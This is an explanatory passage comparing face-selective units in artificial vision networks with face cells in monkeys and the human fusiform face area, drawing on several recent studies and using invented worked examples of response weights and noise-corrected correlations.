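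Animal faces in the training images may partly explain why face units respond to more than human faces. *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024) reports that face-detection software trained only on human faces finds few illusory ones. Further training on animal faces roughly doubled the number it found, closing about half the gap with software trained on illusory faces. Animals differ in colour, fur and the shape of their features, so software needs to use features more general than human skin and eyes to detect them all. ImageNet's 118 dog breeds could have a similar effect on a classifier, though nobody has tested this by removing the dogs from the training images and measuring how the classifier's face units respond to illusory faces.

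### Predicting face responses from other objects

Researchers usually study face cells with faces, and they usually name units after the images that activate them most. In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) recorded how cells in and around the face-selective areas of macaques responded to hundreds of objects. The cells responded more to some non-face objects than to others, and these differences predicted how strongly a cell preferred faces. Colour and simple shape properties did not account for the relationship.

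One way to explain such a result is that a cell responds to a weighted combination of general features:

r = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

where the f are the features of a picture, the c are the cell's weights, and r is its response. The weights define a direction in the space of features, and the response grows as a picture lies further along that direction. Here is an invented example with only two features.

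| Picture | Rounded outline | Paired dark spots | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clock | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Electrical outlet | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Cat's face | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Human face | 4 | 4 | 12 |

A researcher could work out both weights from the responses to the clock and the outlet alone. The clock gives 4c₁ + c₂ = 6 and the outlet gives c₁ + 3c₂ = 7, so c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 2. These weights correctly predict responses of 10 to the cat and 12 to the human face, although neither measurement involved a face.

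A localizer would classify this unit as face-selective, although nothing in it is specific to faces. It would detect only the human face at a threshold of 11, but also the cat at a threshold of 8. Based on the findings of Vinken and colleagues, "face cell" describes what activates a cell most, and it remains open whether the cell computes anything specific to faces. The same caution applies to a face unit in a network, whose weaker responses to other objects may also help reveal its features.

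More recent recordings complicate the account for monkeys. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed macaques about 1,500 human faces and 1,400 objects. They described each picture by its activations in AlexNet's first fully connected layer, then estimated each cell's direction in that activation space separately for faces and for objects. They repeated the estimates for successive short time windows.

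Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the direction for faces matched the direction for objects, as Vinken and colleagues' account predicts. At around 100 milliseconds, the direction for faces changed within about 20 milliseconds, while the direction for objects stayed the same. In 62% of the cells in one face area, the direction for faces clearly reversed along the main dimensions. The cells then began to respond to differences between individual faces, such as the distance between the eyes. The change was strong for human and monkey faces, variable for dogs' faces and weaker for illusory faces.

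AlexNet's units have no such second stage, because each unit outputs one number per image. When Shi and colleagues applied their analysis to units from the same AlexNet layer, the directions for faces and objects agreed. A network's face unit may therefore resemble a monkey's face cell in its first 100 milliseconds, when the cell's response helps tell faces from other things. Shi and colleagues also found that animal bodies without faces sometimes activated face cells more strongly than some faces did, but did not trigger the switch. In monkeys, the change over time separates faces from bodies better than the strength of the response, which is the only measure available for an AlexNet unit.

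### Responses to 515 photographs

The comparisons so far use groups of pictures chosen to isolate a property. Dipani and Ratan Murty instead used ordinary photographs to test how closely face units match the human brain. They took existing brain scans of eight people who had seen the same 515 photographs, averaged the activity in each person's FFA for each photograph, and correlated these averages between people. They did the same for the face-selective units of 35 trained networks, which differed in architecture, training images and task.

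Brain scans are noisy, so even the same person's responses to the same photograph vary. Dipani and Ratan Murty correct for this with

corrected r = r₁₂ / √(r₁₁ × r₂₂)

where r₁₂ is the correlation between two people, or between a person and a network, and r₁₁ and r₂₂ are their reliabilities, meaning how well each one's responses agree with themselves on repetition. A network always gives the same output for the same image, so its reliability is 1.

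After this correction, the median correlation between two people's FFAs was 0.98. The network that matched the brain best overall, a vision transformer, fell short of this by 0.32. *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, a conference abstract by Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), reports lower medians across nine brain areas, 0.71 between people and 0.56 between people and networks. Noise could account for most of the difference. If the scans had a reliability of 0.72, for example, the correction would raise 0.71 to 0.99 and 0.56 to 0.66. It raises the first figure more because comparing two people involves two noisy measurements, while comparing a person with a network involves only one.

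When Dipani and Ratan Murty replaced the usual grey localizer pictures with frames from colour videos, they found largely different sets of face units in the same networks. Neither set matched the brain as well as people's brains matched one another. Which units count as a network's "face units" therefore depends partly on the pictures used to find them, even in a trained network where the preference for faces carries over to new pictures.

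### Predicting the brain without the face units

Face units might still contain the information that makes networks useful for predicting brain activity. To test this, Dipani and Ratan Murty predicted the activity at each point of the FFA from a weighted sum of a network layer's activations. They fitted the weights on 485 photographs and tested the predictions on the other 515. They did this with all the units in the layer, with all except the face units, and with the face units alone.

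Removing the face units hardly changed the accuracy of the predictions, and using them alone made the predictions substantially worse. The units were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient, so information about what activates the FFA must be spread widely over the layer.

Dipani and Ratan Murty fitted new weights after each removal, so their result is compatible with the severe damage that Prince and colleagues caused by removing face units from a classifier. The new weights could use any information the remaining units shared with the removed ones, so the original network may still rely on its face units.

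### Why the two comparisons with the brain sound so different

Janini and Cichy conclude that networks largely reproduce the preferences of the human face area (FFA), whereas Dipani and Ratan Murty conclude that the two are distinct. Their measurements differ less than their conclusions. Across the 40 kinds of picture, Janini and Cichy's face units had an average correlation of 0.73 with the FFA, about 0.25 below the 0.985 reliability of the FFA's own responses. The corresponding gap was 0.32 for the best network on single photographs. Janini and Cichy emphasise how far the match exceeds zero, while Dipani and Ratan Murty emphasise how far it falls short of the match between people.

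Averaging also hides some kinds of disagreement. In the invented responses below, the brain and the face units both average 8 for faces and 2 for objects.

| | Face 1 | Face 2 | Face 3 | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Face units | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The averages match perfectly, but within each category the two rank the pictures in opposite orders. The correlation over all six pictures is still 0.86, because the large difference between faces and objects outweighs the disagreements within each category. Janini and Cichy partly guarded against this by leaving out the faces, which lowered their correlation from 0.73 to 0.59. The units therefore also resemble the FFA in how their responses differ among kinds of non-face pictures, though less strongly.

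The two studies also used different networks. Janini and Cichy used eight with the same architecture, all trained without labels on the same photographs. Dipani and Ratan Murty used 35 that are much more varied, and their results often differ from one network to another. Researchers could run both tests on the same networks to find out how much each difference matters.

*Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex* (van Dyck and Dobs, 2026) ranked several hundred kinds of object by how selective the responses to them were, both in the brains of three people and in networks. Properties related to meaning best explained the ranking in the brains, while mostly visual properties explained it in the networks. This may be one reason for the mismatch, since a network's face units could match the brain on faces and chairs but differ from it on photographs in which appearance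 and meaning diverge.

One such disagreement concerns animal faces. Dipani and Ratan Murty noticed in one person and one network that the network's face units exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces. They confirmed this with new photographs, seven other people and ten networks. The human FFA responded about equally to both kinds of face. The network finding is compatible with Janini and Cichy's result, because they compared animal faces with objects. For example, units with a response of 10 to human faces, 5 to animal faces and 2 to objects would produce both findings.

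Channel 151 might have a graded response of this kind, or it might respond as strongly to cats as to people. Its nine top-activating images fit either possibility. Measuring its activation for human faces, cat faces and matched objects of the same size would show which is correct.
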